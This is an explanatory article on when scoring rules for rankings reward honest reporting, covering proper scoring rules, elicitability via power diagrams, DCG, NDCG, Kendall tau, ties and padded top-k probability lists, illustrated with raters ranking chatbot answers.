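# Incentive compatibility of rank-based scoring: when scoring a ranking rewards an honest ordering

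## Honest rankings and scores that reward them

A method of scoring rankings is incentive compatible when people do best by submitting their honest ranking. Suppose a company pays a rater to read four answers from a chatbot, A, B, C and D, and order them from best to worst. The company wants the order for training the chatbot, and it cannot see what the rater really thinks. Under a flat fee, the rater gains nothing by misordering the answers, but also loses nothing and saves time by not reading them. If the company adds a bonus for agreeing with other raters, a rater who prefers C but expects everyone else to prefer A may earn more by putting A first. A rater who would like the chatbot to be blunter may rank the bluntest answer higher than they honestly would, whatever the pay.

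A ranking is an ordered list of items, here without ties, and the reporter is the person or AI system that submits it. A private signal is information that only the reporter has observed, such as the impression each answer left. A belief is the probabilities the reporter holds after taking in that signal. A scoring rule is a formula that gives a report a number by comparing it with something else, such as a later outcome or another rater's report. The reporter does not know in advance how the comparison will turn out, so it can only judge possible reports by their expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by the reporter's own probabilities.

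Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. All reports tie under the flat fee, so it is proper but not strictly proper, and it gives nobody a reason to be honest.

### One event believed 70% likely

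A linear score gives a reporter r if an event happens and 1 − r if it does not, where r is the probability they reported. This rewards exaggeration. A reporter who believes the event has a 70% chance of happening has an expected score of 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), or 0.3 + 0.4r, which is highest at r = 1. Reporting an honest 70% scores 0.58 on average, while reporting 100% scores 0.70. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, treat the same score written as a penalty and find that the best report is always 0 or 1, depending only on whether the reporter's belief is below or above one half.

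Under a quadratic score, a reporter who states probability r earns 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not. If the reporter believes the probability is 70%, the expected score is 0.79 − (r − 0.7)², which peaks at exactly 70%. Reporting 100% earns 0.70 on average and reporting 50% earns 0.75, both less than the 0.79 for an honest report. The penalty is the squared distance between the report and the belief, so small lies lower the expected score only slightly. Reporting 80% instead of 70% lowers it by 0.01.

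A third rule, the zero-one score, gives 1 if the outcome the reporter called more likely occurs and 0 otherwise. A reporter who believes an outcome is 70% likely expects to score 0.7 with any report above 50%, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. Brehmer and Gneiting derive it by modifying the linear score to remove the incentive to exaggerate. They find the best report for each belief under the linear score, then score the reporter as if he or she had made that report.

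### Why rankings are different

The zero-one score is a poor way to learn whether someone believes 70% or 90%, but it is enough to learn which of two outcomes they think is more likely, because naming the less likely one strictly lowers their expected score. The linear score also reveals this ordering, even though it leads them to report 100% for the more likely outcome instead of their actual probability.

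Rankings of more items work in the same way. Four answers allow only 24 orders. The reporter cannot overstate how much better A is than B, because a ranking does not record the size of the gap. The reporter can lie only by putting some pair of answers in the wrong order. Many distortions that would ruin a set of reported probabilities therefore leave a ranking unchanged, but any distortion that does change the ranking reverses at least one judgment.

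An ordering is a feature of a belief, like an average or a median. A feature is elicitable if some scoring rule is strictly proper for it, meaning that a reporter asked only for that feature does strictly best by giving its true value. In *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, Frongillo and Kash (2012) include rankings in this framework, since asking someone to order outcomes instead of giving a value for each one elicits a feature of what that person privately knows. They also show that some familiar features, such as the smallest interval that contains a given share of the probability, are not elicitable.

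Some orderings also fail, such as ordering by median value. When a reporter is unsure which of two beliefs is right, a ranking's expected score is the weighted average of its expected scores under each. A ranking that beats another under both beliefs must therefore beat it under any mixture of them. Medians can violate this requirement. Suppose that under the first belief, A is worth 3 with probability 60% and 0 otherwise, while B is worth 2 for certain. Under the second, A is worth 1 for certain, while B is worth 0 with probability 60% and 2 otherwise. A has the higher median under both beliefs, 3 against 2 under the first and 1 against 0 under the second. But if the reporter gives the two beliefs equal weight, the median is 1 for A and 2 for B, so the order flips. No rule that scores a ranking against the realized values can therefore make the order of medians the best report for all three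 of these beliefs.

### Which ranking is the honest one

A reporter who is unsure about the items does not yet have an honest ranking to give. Suppose the user's question to the chatbot was ambiguous. The rater sees a 60% chance that the user meant one thing and a 40% chance that the user meant another, and would grade the four answers out of ten as follows.

| Answer | Quality under the first meaning (60%) | Quality under the second meaning (40%) | Expected quality | Expected rank | Chance of being best |
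|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 60% |
| B | 3 | 10 | 5.8 | 1.6 | 40% |
| C | 2 | 9 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 0% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0% |

Ranking the answers by expected quality gives B, C, A, D. Ranking them by expected rank, the average position each answer would take, gives B, A, C, D. Ranking them by the chance of being best puts A first and B second, with C and D tied. All three orderings follow from the same belief, so a ranking is honest only relative to a stated criterion, and a rater who wasn't told the criterion isn't lying by choosing any one of them. Every formula for scoring a ranking favors some criterion, even if its designer didn't choose one.

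Statisticians face the same choice when they rank hospitals or genes from noisy data. *Consistency of Ranking Estimators* (Kenney, 2019) describes several common methods and explains that they differ because they judge differently how serious a ranking error is. Ordering by expected value maximizes the expected total value of the items at the top. Contrary to the paper's claim, ordering by expected rank does not always minimize the expected number of pairs in the wrong order. In the table, the expected-rank order B, A, C, D gets exactly one pair wrong whichever meaning is right. The order A, B, C, D gets none wrong under the first meaning and two under the second, an average of 0.8.

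Another candidate for the honest ranking is the order of the rater's private signals, where the rater privately grades each answer and sorts by grade. Under the usual assumption of normally distributed errors, this matches the order of expected values when all the grades are equally reliable, but the two orders can differ when they are not. Suppose answers vary around an average quality of 5 with a standard deviation of 1. The rater skims one answer and grades it 9, with an error variance of 3, then checks another line by line and grades it 6.5, with an error variance of 0.25. Applying Bayes' rule moves both estimates toward 5, the less reliable one much further, which gives an expected quality of 6.0 for the skimmed answer and 6.2 for the checked one. The skimmed answer therefore ranks first by grade but second by expected quality. It also ranks first by the chance that its quality exceeds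 7, which is about 12%, compared with 4% for the checked answer.

Gu and Koenker's *Invidious Comparisons* (2020) studies this last criterion, the chance that an item belongs to the top group, as an alternative to ranking by expected value, and applies its methods to kidney dialysis centers in the United States. Its results also show that even an honest ranking can be unreliable. When measurement error is about as large as the real variation between items, and both are normally distributed, an item selected for the top tenth may have only about an even chance of belonging there, even under a rule that uses the full distributions. The criteria disagree less with better data, though the choice between them still matters for a rater who reads four answers once. Kenney proves that all reasonable methods converge on the true order if errors shrink fast enough relative to the number of items and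 the assumed distribution of qualities does not have too thin a tail.

### What the reporter cares about

So far the reporter has wanted only a high score. Many reporters also care about how the ranking is used, and a scoring rule that is proper for reporters who care only about their score can fail for them. If promoting the blunt answer costs the rater four cents of expected bonus, and the rater values a blunter chatbot at ten cents, the rater will promote it. Strict properness guarantees that a lie lowers the expected score, but not by how much. Voters are the extreme case, because they usually receive no score and care only about the result.

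Frongillo and Kash show that a single theorem describes every truthful arrangement for both kinds of reporter. For a reporter whom a scoring rule pays, the private information is a belief and the payoff is an expected score. For a reporter who cares about the result, the private information is a value for each possible outcome, and the payoff is the value of the outcome that the report brings about, less any payment. Both payoffs are linear in the private information, apart from a constant. In practice, the designer has to know different things in the two cases, because a score can ignore the reporter's preferences only if the reporter does not care about the outcome.

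A rater who cares only about the score can still have a reason to mislead. If the company shows users only the answer the rater recommends, and then scores the rater's forecast of how users will like it, the rater can make a good score more likely by recommending an answer whose reception is easy to predict. Frongillo and Kash describe this problem for experts who advise on decisions. They show that a standard proper rule does not produce truthful advice when the advice determines which forecast can be checked. In their characterization, the part of the score that depends on the outcome is divided by the probability of choosing the option that produced it. This offsets the expert's influence over the choice, provided that every option whose forecast affects the score has some chance of being chosen.

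### How strong a guarantee

Claims that a rule rewards honesty vary in strength. The strongest is that honesty is best for each reporter whatever the others report, and economists call a rule with this property strategyproof. A majority vote between two answers is strategyproof because voting for the answer one likes less can only help that answer win. A proper score against a later outcome is also strategyproof if the reporter cares only about the score, because the score doesn't depend on other people's reports.

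Under a weaker guarantee, honesty is best for each reporter if the others are honest. This makes honesty an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by deviating alone. This is the usual standard when raters are scored against each other, but it does not rule out other equilibria. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* that when raters are paid for agreement, they may earn as much by all submitting the same fixed ranking as by being honest.

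The third kind of guarantee allows a misreport to raise the expected score, but by no more than a small amount ε. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) calls such rules "ε-approximately proper" in a setting where reporters grade work on several rubric points and receive scores between 0 and 1. Whether a given ε is small depends on how much honesty would otherwise raise the expected score. Under the quadratic score above, reporting 80% instead of an honest 70% lowers the expected score by only 0.01, so an extra gain of 0.01 from misreporting would remove the incentive to report 70%.

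In their usual form, all three guarantees concern the expected score, so they assume that each extra point is worth the same to the reporter. Chen and colleagues give the example of a crowd worker who needs a minimum score to be rehired. Such a worker may prefer a gamble that reaches the minimum more often to an honest report with a higher average score.

### Honesty without effort

A rater who skims four answers and faithfully reports their impression is being honest, but the resulting ranking is nearly useless. Proper scoring rules reward raters for honestly reporting what they believe, but not necessarily for working to form a better belief. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) show that a proper rule can give raters little incentive to do that work. They keep scores between fixed limits, so that the designer cannot simply raise the stakes, and look for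 the proper rule that most increases the expected score of someone who makes the effort over someone who does not.

The zero-one score, which requires only an order, can reward close reading more than the quadratic score does. Suppose a rater initially thinks A and B are equally likely to be the better answer, and close reading will move that probability to 70% for one of them. Reading then raises the expected quadratic score from 0.75 to 0.79, a gain of 0.04. It raises the expected zero-one score from 0.5 to 0.7, a gain of 0.2, which is five times as large on the same scale. This fits the general result that Li and colleagues obtain for a single quantity, where the best rule has a V-shaped expected score with its lowest point at the rater's initial belief. The quadratic score can fall arbitrarily far short of that optimum, although it stays within a constant factor of the best that a designer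 can guarantee without knowing the rater's initial belief.

Averaging over many items can weaken the incentive further. In one of their examples, effort reveals the truth about each of n rubric points with probability 1/n. If the points are scored separately and averaged, the reward for effort shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but under the best rule it does not shrink toward zero as points are added. A simple rule that comes close to the best one lets the reporter choose, after doing the work, which point to be scored on.

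### Distance and noise

The Kendall tau distance, the most common measure here of how far apart two rankings are, is the number of pairs of items that appear in opposite order in the two rankings. Four answers make six pairs, so the distance runs from 0 for identical rankings to 6 for a complete reversal. The orders A, B, C, D and B, C, A, D are at distance 2, since A comes before B and C in the first but after both in the second. Swapping two neighbors in a ranking changes the order of only that pair.

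Researchers also need models of how honest raters come to disagree, and they repeatedly use four. The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a score, and the chance that one item beats another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores, 1/(1 + e^(−difference)). An item has a 50% chance of beating another with the same score, and about a 73% chance if it leads by one point.

In the Thurstone model, each item has a true value, and each rater perceives that value plus normally distributed noise. The rater then sorts the items by perceived value, so the private signal contains more information than the ranking.

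The Mallows model gives a ranking lower probability the further it is from a reference ranking in Kendall tau distance. Chen and colleagues use a form in which the probability is proportional to e^(−distance/η), where a larger η means a noisier rater. In their version, the private signal is itself a ranking.

The Plackett–Luce model builds a ranking from the top, choosing each next item from those that remain with probability proportional to e^(score). Adding noise from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, to each score and then sorting gives each ranking the same probability. With only two items, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

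## Scoring a ranking against an outcome observed later

If the company waits a month to learn how useful each of the four answers was, it can pay the rater by comparing the ranking with those results. One simple payment method comes from economics experiments. In Ohio State University's *Eliciting a Ranking*, a participant ranks options by personal preference, then the experimenter picks two at random and gives the participant the one ranked higher. Any pair might be picked, so the participant does best by ranking every pair in order of preference.

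The company can adapt this by picking two answers at random and paying the rater the realized quality of whichever ranks higher. For the rater in the earlier table, submitting B, C, A, D earns 4.97 on average, while B, A, C, D earns 4.63. If the rater cares only about the payment, and the ranking doesn't affect how useful the answers turn out to be, the rater does best by ordering the answers by expected quality. Other payment rules reward other orders, and for some orders no payment rule works.

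### Power diagrams

A request to rank four answers is a multiple-choice question with 24 possible replies. In *Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions*, Lambert and Shoham (2009) worked out when a payment that depends only on the reply and the later outcome can make the truthful reply to such a question the best one for the respondent.

Their condition is geometric. A belief assigns a probability to each possible outcome, so it can be treated as a point in space. With three possible outcomes, the beliefs fill a triangle whose corners are the three certainties. A question divides this space into one cell per reply, containing the beliefs for which that reply is correct. The question is elicitable exactly when the cells form a power diagram.

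A Voronoi diagram assigns every location to the nearest of several fixed points, called sites. The locations assigned to a site form its cell. A power diagram is a weighted version in which increasing a site's weight enlarges its cell. It assigns a belief t to the site pᵢ with the smallest ‖pᵢ − t‖² − wᵢ, where wᵢ is the site's weight.

The theorem holds because expected scores are linear in probabilities. Frongillo and Kash extend it to private information other than probabilities. Their proof expands the squared distance from the belief t to the site pᵢ, minus the site's weight wᵢ, into ‖t‖² − 2⟨pᵢ, t⟩ + ‖pᵢ‖² − wᵢ, where ⟨pᵢ, t⟩ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The term ‖t‖² is the same for every site, so dropping it doesn't change which site has the smallest value. The remaining terms are a linear function of the belief plus a constant, and with the sign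 reversed they can serve as an expected score. Every power diagram therefore has payments that elicit it.

The converse also holds. If xᵢ lists the payments for reply i under each outcome, the expected payment under belief t is ⟨xᵢ, t⟩. If each reply i has a site at xᵢ/2 with weight ‖xᵢ‖²/4, the reply with the highest expected payment is the one whose site has the smallest weighted distance to t. So for any payments, the beliefs that share a best reply form a cell of a power diagram.

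*Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (Borgwardt and Frongillo, 2017) gives the example of a forecaster who earns 1 for correctly naming tomorrow's weather as sun, rain or snow. The forecaster does best by naming the most likely weather. The beliefs that lead to each reply form a cell of an ordinary Voronoi diagram, drawn on the triangle of possible probabilities with its sites at the corners. Adding a bonus of 0.1 for the reply "sun" gives the sun site more weight, and the forecaster then answers "sun" whenever the probability of sun is within 0.1 of the highest.

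The cells of a power diagram are always convex, so a reply that is correct under two beliefs is also correct under any mixture of them. Ordering items by median value fails this test, as the earlier example showed. Convex cells are enough for a numerical answer that varies continuously, according to a talk abstract from Caltech's *Bray Theory Workshop*, but not for a finite list of replies.

For example, suppose the company asks which of A, B and C will prove best. It wants the reply "A" if A's chance is at least 50%, and otherwise whichever of B and C is likelier. All three cells are convex. When A's chance is exactly 50%, "A" must tie in expected payment with "B" if B is likelier than C, and with "C" if C is likelier than B. Expected payments are linear in the rater's beliefs, so a tie along part of a straight line extends along the whole line, and all three replies tie wherever A's chance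 is 50%. "B" and "C" must also tie wherever B and C are equally likely. The difference between their expected payments is linear and would be zero along these two crossing lines, so it would be zero for all beliefs. "B" and "C" would then always pay the same, and the rater would have no reason to choose the likelier one.

Borgwardt and Frongillo turn the theorem into a test for any proposed question. The boundary between two neighboring cells fixes the difference between their expected payments, up to a positive multiple. A designer can use a linear program to check whether there are multiples that are consistent across all the boundaries. If so, the multiples give a set of payments that rewards honest answers; otherwise, the question is not elicitable. The program can be solved quickly relative to the size of its input, but a full ranking of ten items has 3.6 million cells.

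### Ordering by variance

A company that wants to know which of two chatbots is less predictable may ask a rater to order them by variance. No score based on a single result for each chatbot can elicit this order. Suppose that B's next answer will be worth 4 or 6 with equal probability, a variance of 1. Under one belief A's answer is certain to be worth 0, and under another it is certain to be worth 10. A has zero variance under both beliefs, so B is more variable. But a rater who gives the two beliefs equal weight expects A's answer to be worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, a variance of 25, which makes A more variable. Elicitation requires the beliefs that share a correct reply to form a convex set, and the beliefs that share the reply "B is more variable" do not.

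*Multi-Observation Elicitation* (Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues, 2017) shows that a second observation removes this obstacle. If y₁ and y₂ are independent draws from the same distribution, then ½(y₁ − y₂)² equals the variance on average. The company can run each chatbot twice, compute this quantity for each, and score the ranking against the results as it would against quality. In the example, two draws from A differ by 10 half the time and are equal otherwise, so the quantity averages 25.

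The two draws must be independent under the rater's beliefs. If A is a single answer whose fixed quality the rater doesn't know, grading it twice without error gives the same number twice, so the quantity is zero no matter how unsure the rater was. Two observations can therefore measure variation between draws, but not uncertainty about a fixed fact.

The company can also avoid the problem by asking for different numbers. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (Hu and Kash, 2025) explains that variance is not directly elicitable, but it equals the expected square minus the square of the expected value, and the expected square and expected value are both directly elicitable. The company can ask for these two averages for each chatbot, score them against one result, and work out the order itself.

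### Measures that sort by one number per item

Designers usually start from a familiar formula rather than a criterion, so they need to know which order the formula rewards. Search engineers often use discounted cumulative gain, or DCG. It divides each item's gain, which is its value to the user, by log₂(1 + k), where k is the item's position, and adds up the results. The first four positions therefore have weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43.

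The expected DCG of a ranking is the sum of each position's weight times the expected gain of the item there. If an item with a lower expected gain is directly above one with a higher expected gain, swapping them raises the expected score by the difference between the two weights times the difference between the two expected gains. The ranking with the highest expected score therefore lists the items from highest to lowest expected gain. This is a case of the rearrangement inequality, which states that the sum of the products of two lists of numbers is largest when both lists are in the same order.

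Ranking items by expected gain can produce a different order from ranking them by expected grade. In the standard version of DCG, an item with grade y has a gain of 2^y − 1. *On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility* (Calauzènes and Usunier, 2020) includes this version in a list of common measures. An answer certain to receive grade 2 has a gain of 3. An answer equally likely to receive grade 3 or grade 0 has an expected gain of 3.5, so DCG rewards putting it first, even though its expected grade is 1.5.

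Any position weights that decrease from each place to the next reward the same order. The random-pair payment is one example. With four answers, the top one wins all three of its pairs, the next wins two, and so on, so the weights are in the proportion 3, 2, 1, 0. Ranking is unusual in leaving the designer this much freedom. Frongillo and Kash show that for some questions, such as naming the most likely of three outcomes, the designer can change the payments only by multiplying them all by a positive number and adding an amount that depends on the outcome but not on the reply.

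The weights affect which places the rater has reason to order carefully. Under DCG, wrongly swapping the items in first and second place lowers the expected score 31 times as much as swapping items in ninth and tenth place with the same difference in expected gain. If the designer counts only the top K places, the order of the items below them has no effect on the score, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper for the full ranking.

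#### Normalizing the score

The normalized version, NDCG, divides DCG by the highest DCG that any ranking could have achieved given the actual gains. This keeps the score between 0 and 1 but can change the best order. It is equivalent to dividing each item's gain by that highest DCG before averaging over possible outcomes, so NDCG rewards sorting by expected normalized gain.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that A has a gain of 3 and B has none, and a 60% chance that A has none and B has a gain of 1. A's expected gain is 1.2 and B's is 0.6. Putting A first gives an expected DCG of 1.2 + 0.63 × 0.6, or 1.58, and putting B first gives 1.36. NDCG divides DCG by the best attainable DCG, which is 3 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the item with a nonzero gain has a normalized gain of 1 in both cases. A's expected normalized gain is therefore 0.4 and B's is 0.6. Putting B first now gives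 the higher expected score, 0.85 compared with 0.78 for putting A first.

Normalization gives a case with little at stake the same weight as a case with a lot at stake. This may suit a company that wants every user to get the best of what is available, but it is wrong for one that wants the largest total benefit. If the company tells raters to rank by expected usefulness but scores them by NDCG, a rater who follows the instruction gives up 0.07 in this example.

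#### Other measures of this kind

Several other measures reward sorting by a single number for each item.

| Measure | How it scores a ranking | Best order |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at K | Share of the top K items that prove relevant | Chance of being relevant (only the choice of the top K matters) |
| Squared rank error | Sum of squared differences between reported and true ranks, lower being better | Expected true rank |
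| Reciprocal rank of the best item | 1 divided by the position of the item that proves best | Chance of being best |
| AUC | Share of pairs of one relevant and one irrelevant item that are in the right order | Chance of being relevant, with each case weighted by 1 over its number of such pairs |

For squared rank error, each term expands to the reported rank squared, minus twice the product of the reported and true ranks, plus the true rank squared. Every ranking of n items uses the ranks 1 to n once each, so the sums of the squared terms are fixed and only the products can change the error. By the rearrangement inequality, the expected error is smallest when items are reported in order of their expected true ranks. For the reciprocal rank of the best item, the expected score is the sum, over positions k, of 1/k times the chance that the item in position k proves best.

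### Counting pairs in the wrong order

The Kendall tau distance between the submitted ranking and the true one is also a natural penalty. Its expected value is the sum, over all pairs of items, of the probability that the submitted ranking orders the pair wrongly. The best report is the ranking that minimizes this sum, and in general it cannot be found by computing a single score for each item and sorting by that score.

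Suppose a rater thinks the true order is A, B, C with probability 55% and B, C, A with probability 45%. The expected ranks are 1.9 for A, 1.55 for B and 2.55 for C.

| Report | Expected pairs in the wrong order | Expected squared rank error |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| B, A, C | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| B, C, A | 1.1 | 3.3 |

Suppose a rater thinks A has a 55% chance of finishing ahead of both B and C and a 45% chance of finishing behind both. Kendall tau counts correctly ordered pairs, so it rewards the ranking A, B, C. Squared rank error instead rewards B, A, C, because it penalizes large misses heavily and ranking A second avoids the large miss that would occur if A were ranked first and finished last.

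The two measures also differ in how the best ranking changes with the rater's belief. Under squared rank error, the best ranking puts A first if the probability of the order A, B, C is above two thirds, in the middle if it is between one third and two thirds, and last if it is below one third. Under Kendall tau, A moves from first to last when the probability falls below one half, so a small change in belief can change the ranking a great deal.

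#### Cyclic beliefs

A rater's pairwise beliefs can also form a cycle. Suppose the rater assigns probabilities of 40% to the order A-B-C, 35% to B-C-A and 25% to C-A-B. Then A is 65% likely to be better than B, B is 75% likely to be better than C, and C is 60% likely to be better than A. No ranking agrees with all three judgments. The best report under Kendall tau is A-B-C, with 1.2 expected disagreements, compared with 1.3 for B-C-A and 1.5 for C-A-B. This ranking contradicts the weakest of the three judgments, that C is probably better than A.

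If the company later broke the ranking into pairs, it would record that the rater prefers A to C, even though the rater would have said the opposite if asked about that pair alone, and both answers would be honest. The company could avoid the conflict by asking about each pair separately, but it would then have to deal with the cycle itself.

Many of the usual models of belief rule out cycles. If the rater's belief follows a Plackett–Luce model, the higher-scored item in each pair is more likely to come first, so sorting by score puts every pair in its more likely order. The reference ranking does the same in the Mallows model. Cycles can appear when the rater mixes several such beliefs, for example because the user's question could have had three meanings.

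Cycles also disappear if the later outcome only marks each item as relevant or not and the penalty counts pairs in which a relevant item is ranked below an irrelevant one. The probability that A is relevant and B is not, minus the probability that B is relevant and A is not, equals A's probability of relevance minus B's. Sorting items by their probability of relevance therefore minimizes the expected penalty for every pair. This is why AUC, which also counts pairs, appears in the table of measures for which sorting is optimal.

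#### Finding the best report

Even when the final answer contains no cycle, a reporter may have trouble finding the ranking with the fewest expected disagreements. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the number of items. It is the same calculation as combining voters' rankings under the Kemeny rule, with probabilities in place of vote shares.

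A computer can still find the best report for lists of the length that people usually rank. It can check every order of four answers instantly. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, but a program that builds up the ranking from sets of items needs to examine only about a million sets. A person without such a program is more likely to miss the best report, so their score will partly measure how well they can calculate. Under squared rank error, they only have to estimate each item's average rank and sort the items by it.

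### When items cannot be judged separately

Average precision and expected reciprocal rank are two search measures whose best order depends on how the items' qualities vary together. For each relevant item, average precision takes the share of relevant items among all those from the top of the list down to that item, then averages these shares. Expected reciprocal rank models a user who reads from the top and stops at the first satisfying result. The score is the expected value of 1 divided by the stopping position, counting 0 for a user who never stops.

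When the items above a relevant item are also relevant, it contributes more to average precision but less to expected reciprocal rank, because the user has probably already stopped. Both formulas multiply the relevance of different items together, so their expected values depend on the probability that two items are both relevant, not just on each item's separate probability.

Calauzènes and Usunier illustrate this with the search query "jaguar", which could refer to the animal or the car. Suppose pages A and B are about the animal, page C is about the car, and the user wants the animal with probability 7/12 and the car with probability 5/12. If a relevant page satisfies the user half the time, the expected scores are as follows.

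| Ranking | Expected reciprocal rank | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.434 | 0.722 |
| A, C, B | 0.444 | 0.694 |
| C, A, B | 0.403 | 0.757 |

Expected reciprocal rank is highest when the car page is between the two animal pages, because either kind of user then finds a relevant page early. Average precision is lowest for that ranking, because it separates the animal pages. Of the three rankings, the one with the car page first has the highest average precision, although that page is the least likely to be relevant. When the user wants the car, it is the only relevant page, so its position determines the whole score.

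The effect arises because the pages' relevance is correlated. If each page kept its own chance of being relevant but the three were independent, A, B, C would have a higher expected reciprocal rank than A, C, B (0.430 against 0.420). No rule that uses only each page's chance of being relevant can therefore give the right order in both situations.

Calauzènes and Usunier also prove a general test for whether a measure rewards sorting items by the expected value of some number assigned to each. It does so exactly when, under every belief, any best ranking can be turned into any other by swapping neighbors, with every ranking along the way also a best one. For such a measure, a reporter can reach a best ranking from any starting order by swapping neighbors without ever lowering the expected score.

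Under average precision, a reporter who starts from A, B, C in the jaguar example cannot reach the better order C, A, B by swapping neighbors without first accepting a lower score. Kendall tau also fails the test. Suppose the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B each have a probability of one third. All three are best, with 1.33 expected disagreements each, and any swap of neighbors raises that to 1.67.

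Calauzènes and Usunier tested how common this problem is by drawing beliefs at random and looking for rankings whose expected reciprocal rank could not be improved by swapping two adjacent items. With eight items, nearly 70% of the beliefs had several such rankings, and some had as many as 23. With four items, a quarter of the such rankings that fell short of the best possible score did so by more than 10% of the gap between the best and worst scores. Real beliefs are not uniformly random, so these shares may not apply to human raters. Even so, a poor score under such a measure may come from a poor search for the best ranking rather than from poor or dishonest judgment.

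### Ties

The rankings so far have been strict, but two answers may turn out to be equally good. Werner (2022), in *Elicitability of Instance and Object Ranking*, shows that no score can be strictly proper if the true order has ties and the forecaster must submit a single strict order. When A and B tie, placing A above B is as correct as placing B above A, and the usual scores treat both orders as best.

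Werner's remedy is to treat every pattern of orderings and ties as a separate reply. The set of replies is still finite, and choosing among them becomes a classification problem that some score can elicit. But the list of replies is longer, with 13 patterns instead of 6 orders for three items, and 75 instead of 24 for four.

The simplest score of this kind gives a fixed reward for naming the correct pattern, so it favors reporting the most likely pattern rather than the order of expected quality. If B is certain to be worth 3, while A is worth 2 with probability 60% and 10 otherwise, the most likely pattern has B above A, even though A has the higher expected quality, 5.2. A designer who adds ties in this way should check that doing so has not changed the criterion for ranking.

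Frongillo and Kash's results rule out a score that makes "tie" the best reply only when the rater expects A and B to have exactly the same quality. "A first" must do at least as well as "tie" whenever the rater expects A to be even slightly better. Expected scores change continuously with beliefs, so "A first" must still do as well when the rater expects the two to be equal.

The company can elicit near-ties instead. For two answers, it can pay the rater the realized quality of the one ranked first or, if the rater replies "tie", the average of the two qualities plus 0.1. "Tie" is then the best reply when the expected qualities differ by less than 0.2. With more answers, the near-ties may not be consistent with any ranking. If the expected qualities are 5.00, 5.15 and 5.30, the middle answer nearly ties with both of the others, but those two differ by 0.30, which is too much for a near-tie.

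### Asking for probabilities as well

A ranking doesn't show how confident the rater is, and many of the difficulties above come from choosing the criterion before seeing the rater's beliefs. The company could ask for all of the rater's probabilities and compute whichever order it needs, but that asks a lot of the rater. Resin (2023), in *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules*, proposes a compromise in which the rater lists the k most likely outcomes and gives a probability for each.

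Resin scores the list by spreading the remaining probability equally over the outcomes that are not on it, a step called padding, and applying a standard proper rule to the result. One such rule is the Brier score, a penalty that adds up the squared differences between each outcome's stated probability and 1 if it occurred or 0 if it did not. If the listed probabilities are accurate, the expected penalty is 1 minus the sum of the squared padded probabilities. The expected penalty therefore falls as the list captures more of the probability, and it is lowest for the true list of the k most likely outcomes.

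Suppose five answers have chances of 50%, 40%, 5%, 3% and 2% of proving best. A rater who names the first as if it were certain has an expected Brier penalty of 1.00. Stating its 50% probability instead lowers the penalty to 0.69, and listing the top two with their probabilities lowers it to 0.587. Reporting all five probabilities lowers it only to 0.586, so a rater gains little under the Brier score by adding unlikely answers. Resin proves that extending a true list never makes its expected score worse, so a company can compare raters who submit lists of different lengths.

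The choice of scoring rule matters more for short lists. The logarithmic score penalizes a reporter by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Suppose one of five outcomes has a probability of 99% and another has the remaining 1%. If the reporter lists only the first, padding splits the 1% evenly among the other four, giving each 0.25%. The expected penalty is then about 25% higher than for reporting the full belief under the logarithmic score, but only 0.4% higher under the Brier score. The logarithmic score is more sensitive because the errors padding introduces are large relative to the 1% probability, while the Brier score depends on their absolute size, which is tiny.

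Padding can also reward a dishonest list. Suppose a rater's probabilities for four outcomes are 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%, and the company asks for the top two. An honest list with 50% and 20% leaves 30%, which padding splits into 15% for each remaining outcome, giving an expected Brier penalty of 0.665. If the rater instead lists the first and last outcomes with their true probabilities of 50% and 10%, padding assigns 20% to each of the other two. This reproduces the rater's full belief and lowers the expected penalty to 0.660. Resin prevents this by checking whether any listed probability is below the padded ones. If so, the rule drops the least likely entries until the list is consistent, scores what is left and adds a small extra penalty.

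The listed outcomes can also be whole orders. In the example with Kendall tau and squared rank error, a list reading "A, B, C: 55%; B, C, A: 45%" contains the rater's full belief. The company could then compute A, B, C for one measure and B, A, C for the other, so the rater would not have to guess which measure it meant to use. For longer rankings, a short list of orders may cover only a small part of the probability. The company could instead ask for the shortest list that covers, say, 90%, but Resin's padded scores do not make that list the best report, and Resin left open whether any score could.

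Treating each order as a separate outcome also ignores how much different orders have in common. A, B, C and A, C, B disagree about only one pair, but predicting one earns no credit when the other occurs. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, address a related problem in checking whether forecasts of whole orders are calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. They define a hierarchy of calibration requirements, because treating rankings as classes misses predictions about pairs and about the top k places. A forecast can be right about every pair and still be wrong about whole orders. If the true order is A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half, a forecaster who gives all six orders equal probability is correct that each pair could go either way, but gives a two-thirds chance to four orders that never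 occur.

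## Training losses that turn numbers into rankings

Most ranking systems give each item a number and sort by it. To rank thousands of answers that no rater has read, the company can train a model to score each one, then list them from highest score to lowest. Training adjusts the model to lower a loss, which is a penalty for scores that fit the data badly.

The ranking measure makes a poor training loss. Raising one answer's score from 2.0 to 2.1 usually changes neither the order nor the NDCG, so small adjustments don't show which way to change the scores. Engineers therefore minimize a surrogate loss, a smoother formula used in place of the measure. They usually choose a convex function, which is bowl-shaped, so a computer can find its lowest point by moving downhill. However, the scores that minimize the surrogate loss may put the items in the wrong order.

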